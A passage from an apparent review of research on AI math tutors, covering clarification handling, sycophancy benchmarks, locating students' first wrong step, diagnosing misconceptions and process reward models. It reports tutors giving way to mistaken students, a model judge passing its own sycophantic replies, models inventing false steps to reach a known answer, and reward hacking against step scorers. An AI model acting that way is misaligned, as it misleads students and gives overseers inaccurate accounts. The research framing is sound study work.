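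They also scored each final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation. Code had about twice as many traces as prose, probably because an early assumption shapes the whole structure of a program. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but revised their work to match it only 86.4% of the time. Asking for a chain of thought made almost no difference to success or to the traces left behind.

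An explicit instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer did help. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the average contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. However, the experiments with such remedies had only 200 trials in total, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring. Lin and colleagues present the result as a clue to the cause and don't claim that the instruction solves the problem.

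The same thing could happen in a lesson. Suppose the tutor guesses that the student with the box thinks the height is the longer side, and the student replies, "No, I know the length is longer, I just wrote it backwards." If the tutor says "Great!" and then explains again which side is longer, it has acknowledged the clarification without using it. It is not known whether tutor models do this as often as Gemini did in coding tasks.

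### Giving way to a student who is wrong

A tutor may also correctly identify a student's mistake, then back down when the student objects. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, published a benchmark for it in May 2026. It contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects, each of which becomes a set of short dialogues. The student states the misconception with low, medium or high confidence, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back in one of three ways:

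- by citing an authority, as in "My notes say" followed by the misconception
- by appealing to the tutor's sympathy, as in "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again"
- by bringing in an advanced context where the claim might hold.

Only the tutor's next reply counts. It fails if it endorses the misconception or makes the correction unclear. Any amount of warmth is acceptable as long as the correction stays clear.

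GPT-5.2 gave way in 14.2% of the test dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%, but under different kinds of pressure:

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or another authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to sympathy | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

In one dialogue, the student claimed that the only solution of x² = 9 is x = 3. GPT-5.2 began to explain that solving the equation means finding every number whose square is 9. The student then brought up complex analysis, where mathematicians sometimes keep only one root, and GPT-5.2 agreed that 3 was correct in that setting. But the student's problem was ordinary algebra, so the answer should also have included −3.

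The student's confidence made little difference, with one exception. Claude gave way to an advanced context 27% of the time when the student had sounded unsure at the start, but 12% to 14% otherwise.

The overall rate probably understates sycophancy. GPT-5.2 and Claude also judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases where the two models disagreed, finding 520 of them sycophantic. As a judge, GPT-5.2 had flagged none of its own replies. The researchers also checked 98 replies on which the models had agreed, and found 10 sycophantic ones that both had passed. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%.

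The benchmark covers only replies, so when a model agrees with a mistaken student, the results can't show whether the model's reasoning also reached the student's view (a wrong verdict) or correctly rejected it (a contradictory reply).

Newer models vary widely in how often they reject correct work when a student doubts it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The student presents a correct solution but insists it must be wrong, because friends, the professor and the answer key all have a different result. On problems it had solved by itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct work 1.6% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 50.0% of the time.

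A model's skill at solving the problems only roughly predicted how often it confirmed correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the problems and confirmed 96.5% of the correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many, 95.5%, but confirmed only 78.0%. The test never had the student ask neutrally about correct work, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault.

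### When the student is right to object

Now suppose the student with the box has the right answer, 288, and the tutor has calculated 248. The tutor asks the student to check the multiplication. The student replies, "I've checked it three times, and the answer sheet has 288 too."

This sounds just like the pressure in the two benchmarks, but here the tutor should give way. If it holds firm, it defends an early mistake against good evidence, as happened in the derailed chains above. The false alarms in the algebra dialogues and the Munich exam showed that such cases occur.

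Neither benchmark includes a student who objects and is right. The student always defends a misconception in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark and always doubts correct work in *TrussTutor-Bench*. A tutor that judged correctly at the start and never changed its mind would get full marks on both, but it would be a poor tutor because it would also reject valid objections. To distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, a benchmark would have to pair each mistaken objection with a justified one in the same words.

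An objection is evidence, though usually weak evidence. Take some invented figures. A tutor's verdict against a student is wrong 5% of the time. Students object to 80% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones. The probability that the tutor is wrong, given an objection, is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The student's objection has more than tripled the chance that the tutor is wrong, so the tutor should work the problem again. But the tutor is still right five times out of six, so it shouldn't simply agree. An answer sheet showing 288 would be much stronger evidence than the student's insistence, but the tutor has only the student's word that the sheet shows this.

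Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions on matters such as notation. Whether zero counts as a natural number is a convention, so class notes can settle it for that class, but they can't settle what 6 × 4 × 12 is.

Some cases are less clear-cut. One student in the benchmark said that a minimum wage never causes unemployment, then cited class notes that said it has no effect on jobs. GPT-5.2 replied that this was the correct answer for the course, and the researchers marked the reply as sycophantic. "Never" is too strong, but economic models differ on this, as GPT-5.2 pointed out. A better reply would have kept the correction and explained which model the notes might be based on.

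## Finding the first wrong step in a student's solution

It seems natural that a tutor model able to find the volume of the box, 288, could also find the mistake in a solution that ends in 72. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model can solve the problem.
2. It reads the student's steps as the student wrote them.
3. It can compare the two solutions and find where they first differ.
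4. The first difference is the first wrong step.

All four hold for the box. The model has a length of 12. The student has a length of 3, which comes from the first line, 2 × length = 6.

A student's solution can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. For example, a student might start with 6 × 4 = 24 where the reference starts with 2 × 6 = 12. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the earliest wrong step in worked solutions. It instructed the model not to count a valid method that differed from the reference as an error, or a step that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong result, such as 6 × 4 × 3 = 72.

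The other premises are harder to judge without experiments.

### Locating errors with the solution in hand

Srivatsa and colleagues gave the model correct solutions so that its own ability to solve the problems would not affect the results. They used two sets of incorrect step-by-step solutions, all written by language models, not children. VtG has 1,002 solutions to school word problems, with about six steps each. Teachers had marked the first wrong step in each solution. The test portion of PRM800K has 2,077 solutions to harder, competition-style problems, with about 13 steps each.

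Six models had to name the first wrong step under three conditions:

- *Unaided.* The model saw only the problem and the student's solution.
- *With the reference solution.* The model also saw a correct solution from the data set.
- *With a corrected solution.* The model first used the reference to rewrite the student's solution, changing only what was wrong. It then compared the student's solution with this corrected version.

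On the school problems, GPT-4o found 54% of first errors unaided, 64% with the reference solution and 65% with the corrected solution. On the harder problems, it found 39%, 44% and 49%. The table gives the school results for five of the models and how often each solved the problems itself.

| Model | Solved the problem | Located the error unaided | With the reference | With a corrected solution |
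|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 83.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.2% | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 83.1% | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Random guess | – | 18.3% | – | – |

The best models missed more than a third of the errors even when they were given a correct solution, so the assumption that they could find errors by comparing the student's solution with a correct one was weak.

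When GPT-4o had the corrected solution and still chose the wrong step, it was off by one step 61% of the time. With that solution, it chose the right step or one next to it in about 86% of cases, but the solutions are so short that a random guess would do so about 44% of the time.

The prompt also told the models to write only the step number, so they could not write out a comparison before answering. OpenAI's solve-first prompt removed this limitation. The scores may understate what these models could do with a chain of thought.

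All six models are also old now, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The closest recent figures are the 73% to 78% given earlier for four commercial tutors, but those came from an automatic evaluator that scored replies, not step numbers.

### Why the steps need to match

A reference solution is often hard to compare with a student's work. For the box, it might be a single line:

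volume = 6 × 4 × (2 × 6) = 288

The student wrote three lines, and the first two have no counterpart here. A corrected version of the student's own solution is easier to use:

1. length = 2 × 6
2. length = 12
3. volume = 6 × 4 × 12 = 288

Each line now has a counterpart, but the lines in the first pair don't match. A problem in the study about kitchens in a space station shows the same difficulty. The student's solution had six steps and the reference solution had three, and they shared no intermediate result until the student's fourth step.

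Matching the steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy over the reference by only 1 point on school problems, but by almost 6 points on the longer, harder solutions. Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, gained 12 points on school problems.

Srivatsa and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict which errors the language models would locate. The strongest predictor was how closely the reference or corrected solution resembled the student's work up to the error, which accounted for 18% of the predictive weight. The position of the error accounted for 13%, and whether the language model had solved the problem accounted for 1%. These associations don't establish causes, but they fit the experiment's results.

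Models tended to flag misreadings too late and missing or extra quantities slightly too early, but showed no clear tendency either way with calculation errors.

### The model trained for mathematics

Qwen2.5-Math 72B, a model tuned for mathematics, solved more of the harder problems than any other model in the experiment (87%), but it was the worst at using a solution to find a student's error. On school problems, its accuracy fell from 45% unaided to 30% with the reference solution, and to 19%, no better than guessing, with its own corrected version. Unaided, it did slightly better than Llama 3 70B, so being good at mathematics didn't make it bad at finding errors in general.

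Qwen's corrected solutions often left the student's first error in place and invented false steps later to reach the reference answer. In the box example, this would mean keeping the length of 3 and writing 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 288. In the published example, Qwen gave several contradictory values for the same unknown, although it could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem itself. People who checked a sample of the rewritten solutions rated about 70% of Qwen's as correct, compared with at least 93% for every other model. These flawed corrections don't explain why the reference alone also lowered Qwen's score on school problems, since no rewriting was involved.

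A model can also distort its reasoning to reach a wrong answer. Ikram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to explain how a student might have got 4 on a problem about plastic spoons whose correct answer is 10. Claude calculated 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason. The researchers call this "correct-then-fudge" and filter out such chains. When a model is given the answer its reasoning must reach, the steps it writes may be very unlike those a student would take.

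Shi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math 72B with the general-purpose model of the same size on mistakes in schoolwork, again written by machines. The two were almost equal at solving problems with follow-up questions (83.2% for the mathematics model and 82.2% for the general one). But the mathematics model scored lower on finding errors (73.5 against 78.6) and corrected fewer solutions (81.0% against 89.5%). The gap was wider, 53.8 to 65.8, on a combined score for correcting the solution, locating the error and giving the reason for it. Training a model to solve problems can evidently leave it worse at finding, explaining and correcting mistakes, though this comparison covers only two versions of one model from 2024.

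### How closely solving and locating go together

Another test of the argument is whether a model is more likely to locate an error in a problem it can solve. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no results are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. It was below 0.14 for every model and condition, and 0.05 for GPT-4o working unaided on school problems. Given GPT-4o's overall rates of solving problems and locating errors, 0.05 means that it located errors only about 6 percentage points more often in problems it had solved than in problems it had not.

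Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* They had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a worked solution, and then assess a solution to each. On the harder problems, GPT-5 assessed the solution correctly 70.5% of the time when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it hadn't.

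This result may be unreliable because the models and the benchmark may have numbered the steps differently. When a solution contained an error, GPT-5 named the right step only 5% to 7% of the time. In one published example, a problem about tan 315°, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the human annotator had marked, but called it step 3 where the annotator had labelled it step 2. The benchmark numbers its steps from 0, so if the models counted from 1, many correct locations would have been scored as wrong.

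The solving scores look odd too. GPT-5 supposedly solved only 30.5% of the harder problems, while GPT-4o solved 76% of a set from the same collection in the earlier study.

If the location scores are unreliable, the gap between 70.5% and 24.6% may come mostly from solutions with no error, which GPT-5 accepted 87% of the time. The problems GPT-5 could solve were probably easier, so the solutions it assessed for them were probably more often correct. That alone could produce a large gap, even if solving a problem didn't help GPT-5 locate an error. The study is therefore weak evidence against the earlier finding.

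### Reading what the student wrote

The experiments so far used typed steps, which are easy to read. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real students' handwritten work. Teachers had described each image and answered questions about it. All the models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct and what errors it contained.

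They were also worse at describing work that contained an error. On the same problem, their answers to questions such as how many squares a student had drawn were about 6 to 10 points less accurate when the student had made a mistake. The gap remained when one of the researchers redrew a sample of the images neatly, so messy handwriting wasn't the main reason.

A more likely reason is that models fill in what a correct solution would contain. One student drew 12 squares for cups of red paint, but one model's answer was 9, the number in a correct drawing. For four models examined more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what most students with correct work had drawn.

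A model may not read a student's steps as written, and having the right answer can make it more likely to misread them. A tutor that reads 2 × length = 6 as length = 2 × 6 will find nothing to correct. Such misreadings are probably rarer with typed work, but the study didn't measure that. The models judged correctness better when they were given teachers' descriptions of the images, but still not as well as they answered other kinds of question from the images alone.

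### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A wrong final answer at least tells the tutor that there is an error to find. Now suppose the box is 2 units high and 4 wide, with a length still twice the height. A student writes:

1. length = 2 + 2 = 4
2. volume = 2 × 4 × 4 = 32

The student has taken "twice the height" to mean "two more than the height". The correct length is 2 × 2, which is also 4, so every result matches the correct solution. The mistake is visible only in the plus sign, and would not show at all if the student had written just "length = 4".

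Solving 2*h* = *h* + 2 gives *h* = 2, so the two readings agree only at that height. A tutor that suspects the mistake can change the height to 5. A student making the mistake would then give a length of 7 instead of 10.

Imran and Bulathwela found that correct answers with flawed reasoning are concentrated in a few questions. Their data from the Eedi platform contained 20,964 responses to 15 questions, each with the student's explanation. Expert raters had identified 343 of these cases, and 71% came from two questions. In one, (−8) − (−5), a student explained that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3, which is the correct answer. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Question writers can prevent many of these cases by checking whether a known misconception leads to the right answer, and changing the numbers if it does.

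The detection rates given earlier, 84% for the leading model (Gemini 3 Flash) and 57% for T5, come from only 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning, which the researchers kept out of T5's training data. Gemini flagged 51 and T5 flagged 35. With so few cases, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 91%, and T5's from 45% to 69%.

The study's ratio of about four false alarms per detection depends on how common correct answers with flawed reasoning are among all responses, including wrong answers. A tutor that screened only correct answers might do better. About 27 of every 1,000 correct answers in the full data set rested on flawed reasoning, so at Gemini's rates the ratio would fall to about 2.6, though most warnings would still be wrong.

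The two Llama models in the study caught about as many misconceptions as Gemini but accepted only 55% to 68% of the sound reasoning, compared with Gemini's 94%. A model can have a high detection rate simply because it flags too much reasoning as flawed.

T5 and BERT, another small model trained for the task, could almost always tell right answers from wrong ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had learned to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning. When one missed a misconception, the answer had influenced its prediction more than the explanation had. Gemini showed a milder form of the same weakness. On solutions from PRM800K, it detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the answer was wrong but 83% when it was right.

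Imran and Bulathwela recommend that a tutor respond to a warning with a follow-up question rather than a correction. Asking for the volume of a box 5 units high, for example, exposes the mistake if the student doesn't understand, and takes little effort to answer if the student does.

### From the wrong step to its cause

A tutor that has found a student's first wrong step still has to work out why the student made it. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) on this task. They used 100 excerpts from spoken mathematics lessons with human tutors, each containing a student response that needed a diagnosis.

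The models chose from six labels. Five described causes: the student was unsure, used numbers from another problem, picked the wrong operation, had a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea), or made a slip while carrying out the right method. The sixth was for excerpts with too little information to decide. Two researchers labelled the excerpts independently and then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

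The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the researchers' final labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.57 against those labels, so combining them didn't help.

The models agreed with one another partly because they made the same mistake. Whatever the true label, their most common error was to diagnose a conceptual gap. They did this in 11 of 18 judgements about slips, and recognised the slip in only 4. They also labelled only about 10 of the 100 excerpts as having too little information, while the researchers gave 21 that label. In one excerpt, the student's answer was cut off partway through a division, after two correct statements, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

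The human labels may contain errors. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 excerpts, and their kappa was 0.59, about the same as the best model's agreement with the final labels. The sample also included only six slips, so the figures above cover just 18 judgements. But random disagreement over hard cases wouldn't bias all three models towards the same label.

One teacher the researchers interviewed worried that students who keep getting lessons on concepts after mere slips will conclude that they are bad at mathematics. Checking with a second model offers little protection, because it is likely to have the same bias.

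### Matching a mistake to known misconceptions

Six labels are too broad to tell a tutor what to explain. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the student's specific misconception from a list of 546. They used 922 real conversations in which the human tutor had rated a misconception as at least 75% likely. Most of the misconceptions occurred only once, and none of those in the test set appeared in training.

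Their method has three stages:

1. *Generate.* A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short guess at the misconception.
2. *Retrieve.* A second, much smaller model turns the guess and all the labels on the list into sets of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The labels closest to the guess become candidates.
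3. *Rerank.* A language model reads the candidates and puts them in order of how well they fit.

Splitting the task into generating and reranking stages helped. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the whole list at once, it put the right label first less often than a simple keyword-matching program. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got the best overall results after training for both stages. A school could run a model of that size itself, without sending students' conversations to an outside company.

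Reranking helped because the retrieval stage relies largely on wording. With Claude, it moved the correct label to first place in 73 of 229 cases. In one remaining error, the system decided that a student had calculated a percentage of the new value instead of the original, when the student actually believed that, for example, a 10% fall undoes a 10% rise. Both labels are about percentages of changed values, but they need different explanations.

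Sometimes a student's answer fits more than one explanation of the error. One student answered 14 for 7². The human tutor labeled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labeled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both errors give 14 because the exponent is 2. Asking for 7³ would help, since a student who multiplies the base by the exponent would write 21. As with the box of height 2, asking another question with different numbers is more useful than analyzing the old answer further.

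To build realistic simulated students, Ikram and colleagues developed a way to generate several explanations for the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 writes 12 possible chains of reasoning for each answer. Other models check that each chain leads to the answer and sounds like a seventh-grader, and a final check keeps one chain for each distinct misconception. A tutor could use a similar list to choose a question that would help distinguish between the explanations.

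Mitton and colleagues' test can't show whether their system over-diagnoses, because every conversation in it contained a misconception that a tutor was fairly sure about. The system never had to decide that a mistake was only a slip or that there wasn't enough evidence.

### Whether a chain of thought helps with diagnosis

Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its mathematics, but the effect on diagnosis is less consistent. *MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect with 807 mathematics questions and 290 reading questions for American school students. Each question had four answer choices, each paired with the reasoning behind it. The model saw one choice and had to pick the reasoning that led to it.

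In one question, each side of a 3-inch square grows by 3 inches, and the student must say how many times larger the area becomes. The correct answer is 4, and a student who answers 9 has squared the change in length. The table shows how often four models matched a wrong answer to the reasoning behind it, with and without a chain of thought.

| Model | Maths, direct answer | Maths, chain of thought | Reading, direct answer | Reading, chain of thought |
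|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 66.1% | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.2% | 55.3% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 27.1% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

In mathematics, a chain of thought helped the two stronger models a little and hurt the two weaker ones, while in reading it hurt all four.

GPT-3.5's score of 14.7% is well below the 25% expected from random choice, so something pulled it towards the wrong choices. The same chain-of-thought approach raised its accuracy at answering the mathematics questions from 53% to 83%. The model may have used the extra steps to solve the problem and then picked the reasoning behind the correct answer. The prompt could have encouraged this by telling it to put its reply in a field named "Correct Choice".

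PedCoT, another method from 2024, uses a prompt based on how teachers think about mistakes, which is meant to improve the model's chain of thought. On Imran and Bulathwela's 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning, it detected 59%, compared with 84% for a prompt written for that task. However, PedCoT was designed to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning, not misconceptions behind correct answers.

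Comparisons with newer models are usually between different amounts of reasoning, and more reasoning has made little difference. With a larger thinking budget, Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy across the three types of Eedi response fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%. In Cohn and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.6 Flash at its maximum setting agreed with the human labels no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash at a medium one. When Ikram and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to continue a student's faulty reasoning, it reached the student's answer 50.6% of the time with low effort and 49.9% with high effort.

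The content of a model's chain of thought seems to matter more than its length. Rewriting the student's solution before answering is also a form of reasoning, and it helped most of the models Srivatsa and colleagues tested because it kept them close to the student's steps. Solving the problem from scratch can lead a model away from those steps.

One result does favour reasoning models. In *MalruleLib*, Qwen3-80B-Think and Llama 3.3 70B both solved about 70% of problems correctly. After seeing one of a student's mistakes, Qwen3 predicted the student's answer to a different kind of question 56% of the time, and Llama 35%. The two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause. Qwen3 also had difficulty following a wrong rule. When the researchers described the misconception in words, so that the models only had to apply it, Qwen3 gave the student's answer just 54% of the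 time.

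## Detecting errors in the tutor's own reasoning

If the tutor model itself misreads the box problem, writes 2 × length = 6 and gets 72, a program with an answer key could compare 72 with the correct answer, 288, and hold back the reply. But students often bring problems that have no answer key, and answer keys don't cover judgements such as why a student made a mistake.

Even without an answer key, a calculator or a proof checker, three signals can reveal an error in a chain of thought: scores from a model trained to judge each step, agreement among repeated attempts at the same problem, and the wording of the chain. Researchers have tested all three mostly outside tutoring, on mathematics and science problems.

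### Scores for each step

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score each step of a chain, not only the final answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a typical design. A program inserts a marker after every step. At each marker, a small added network turns the scoring model's internal state into a probability that the step is correct. If *r*ₜ is that probability for step *t*, the probability that the first error is at step *j* is

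*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

This example gives the faulty chain for the box invented scores of 0.8 for 2 × length = 6 (line 1), 0.4 for length = 3 (line 2) and 0.7 for 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 (line 3). The probability that the first error is in line 1 is 0.2. For line 2 it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and for line 3 it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.10. The remaining 0.22 is the probability that the chain has no error. The program would correctly flag the chain but blame line 2, although the first error is in line 1.

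Scorers often mark the wrong step as the error when they see only the steps up to the one they are judging. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report that without the later steps, their scorer found the first error in 49% of cases, marked the wrong step in 38% and missed the error in 13%. With the later steps, it marked the wrong step in 16%. Many of the steps it had marked wrongly before were detours that looked like mistakes until a later step used them.

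A tutor program that checks a finished chain of thought before replying already has the later steps. In *GPRM*, reading them added only about 10% to the token count. Scoring a chain while the model is still writing it would take far more computation, because the program would first have to generate an ending.

Scorers also differ in what they do after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats errors as permanent, so once a chain contains one, every longer version of the chain counts as faulty. That is a poor fit for reasoning models, which sometimes get out of a mistake unaided. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound chain, and that it repairs a broken one. The score for the chain so far is then

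new score = old score × (1 − break) + (1 − old score) × repair

Suppose the misread line brings the score for the box down to 0.1. The model then writes, "Wait, the length is the longer side, so it's 12." If that step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Allowing repairs slightly improved the results on every test Gan and colleagues ran.

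Training a scorer usually requires people to label steps one by one, which is expensive. Gadetsky and colleagues avoided this by using a language model to evaluate possible labels. They marked the steps of a solution with plus signs up to a possible error and a minus sign at the error, then measured the probability the model assigned to those marks. Judging many solutions together worked better than judging each alone. But this training signal is unreliable where the language model's own judgments are. The marks could also receive a high probability simply because every solution in the batch had its error at the same position, so the researchers had to add a correction.

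A step score also becomes less reliable if developers use it to train the model it is meant to check. The model can learn to write steps that score well without being right, which researchers call *reward hacking*. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on scores from a conventionally trained scorer, training collapsed within 50 rounds. Their unsupervised scorer held up better but didn't prevent the problem in every model.

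### ProcessBench and its F1 score

The usual test for step scorers is ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from 3,400 worked solutions to math problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step in each or recorded that there was none. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed on it. They discarded about 30%, mostly because of disagreement, so the remaining solutions are probably clearer than average.

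Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. For faulty chains, accuracy *a* is the share in which the detector names the right step. For correct chains, accuracy *b* is the share that the detector passes as correct. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

If a test has 100 faulty chains and 100 correct ones, a detector that flags every chain and happens to name the right step in each faulty one is 100% accurate on the faulty chains and 0% accurate on the correct ones. The ordinary average of these accuracies is 50%, but F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. A detector that passes every chain also scores 0. One that finds 60 of the errors and passes 90 of the correct chains scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72.

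*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) supports the suspicion that mismatched step numbers lowered GPT-5's location scores in Zhang, Fu and Jin's test. After the researchers converted the models' answers to the benchmark's numbering, Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model than GPT-5, named the right step in 52% of faulty solutions to school problems and 33% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark.

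The table compares three step scorers from 2026 with o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that was only prompted to check each solution.

| Detector | School problems (F1) | Omni-MATH (F1) | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini with a prompt | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Gan and colleagues | – | – | 65.8 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, no labels | 58.3 | 39.8 | about 48 |

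A general reasoning model from two years earlier beats all three specialised scorers, probably because it can work through the mathematics at length before giving a verdict. The scorers have the advantage of being small, and they are more useful than their scores suggest when the task is only to pick the best of several answers. When choosing among eight solutions to each problem, Gadetsky and colleagues' scorer was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for scorers trained on labels. A modest scorer may therefore be enough for a tutor that needs a correct solution, but it will not be enough for one that must identify which line to redo.

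F1 can also make a detector look more reliable than it would be in tutoring. About two-thirds of the chains in ProcessBench are faulty, whereas most of a good tutor's chains on school problems should be correct. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 are faulty. On school problems, the 14-billion-parameter scorer locates the error in 62.3% of faulty chains and accepts 93.4% of correct ones, so it would locate about 31 errors and raise about 63 false alarms. By the same calculation, o1-mini would locate 44 errors and raise 20 false alarms. But a false alarm about the tutor's own chain may only lead the tutor to try the problem again, which is much less harmful than telling a student that correct work is wrong.

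The benchmark's chains are also short, averaging about five steps on school problems and fewer than ten on olympiad problems. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before replying to a student.

### Searching for the step where an error began

A detector can notice that something is wrong without knowing where it started, as with the "furosemide-producing beta cells". Wang and colleagues designed a method that works back from the visible problem to its origin. It needs no training, only repeated questions to an existing language model:

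1. Check whether each step follows from what came before and gives a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first of these checks but fails the other, split that part of the chain into smaller steps and check again.
3. List up to five steps where the error might have begun, including the one where it became visible.
4. Rewrite each of those steps and test whether the new version fits the steps around it.
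5. Compare the candidates, taking account of their order and the results so far, and choose one.

The rewriting test can mislead. Correcting the first line for the box to length = 2 × 6 makes it contradict the next line, length = 3, which came from the error. Wang and colleagues use the test only as supporting evidence. The final comparison matters most, because without it one model located only 45% of the errors in ProcessBench's school problems, down from 68%.

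The full method could add little on those problems. Compared with a method that only checks forwards, it located 6 percentage points more errors with one language model, 1 or 2 points more with two others and no more with the fourth. On medical chains with planted errors, it located 8 to 15 points more errors but passed 2 to 11 points fewer of the correct chains. An error in a short school problem usually shows within a line or two, so a tutor for such problems would gain little from the extra work, but the method looks more useful for long chains.

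### An audit of GPT-6 Astra

ProcessBench results for o1-mini are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model locates errors. *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a November 2026 study by Li, Song and colleagues, offers some evidence. They asked GPT-6 Astra to find the errors in chains that had ended in wrong answers to hard questions. Most of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. GPT-6 Astra saw the question and the chain but not the correct answer. It named 3,197 error locations and wrote a short correction for most of them.

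A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked a random sample of 48 locations and confirmed 42 (87.5%) as real errors. It also accepted 33 of the 42 corrections. With a sample this small, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be between 75% and 94%.

The figure is encouraging, but it measures less than F1 does. The audit covered only chains already known to be wrong, so it can't show how often GPT-6 Astra would flag a correct chain, and it doesn't count the errors GPT-6 Astra missed. The auditor was also a model from the same company, and if both models tend to make the same mistakes, the audit could accept a wrong error location.

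### Agreement among repeated attempts

A language model chooses each token with some randomness, so it can write a different chain each time it attempts the same problem. In *self-consistency*, a program collects several chains and takes the most common final answer. The share of chains that reach that answer is a rough measure of confidence. If nine out of ten chains give 288 as the volume of the box, the tenth probably contains an error. If the answers split between 288, 72 and 248, the tutor shouldn't rely on any of them yet.

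In an early use of repeated sampling in tutoring, Pardos and Bhandari filtered out wrong algebra hints from ChatGPT for *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023). Models at that time made many more mistakes in school algebra than current ones do, so there were more wrong hints to remove.

Voting works on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any given problem, and its attempts are independent. The probability that at least three of five attempts are right is

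10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Suppose another model also averages 80%, but it always solves the same four-fifths of the problems and always misreads the rest. A vote leaves its accuracy at 80%, because all five attempts at a misread problem contain the same misreading. The wrong answers are also unanimous, so the program has no warning. Voting can lower accuracy when a model usually, but not always, makes the same mistake on a problem. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and its other attempts all give the same wrong answer, a vote of five will be right only 32% of the time.

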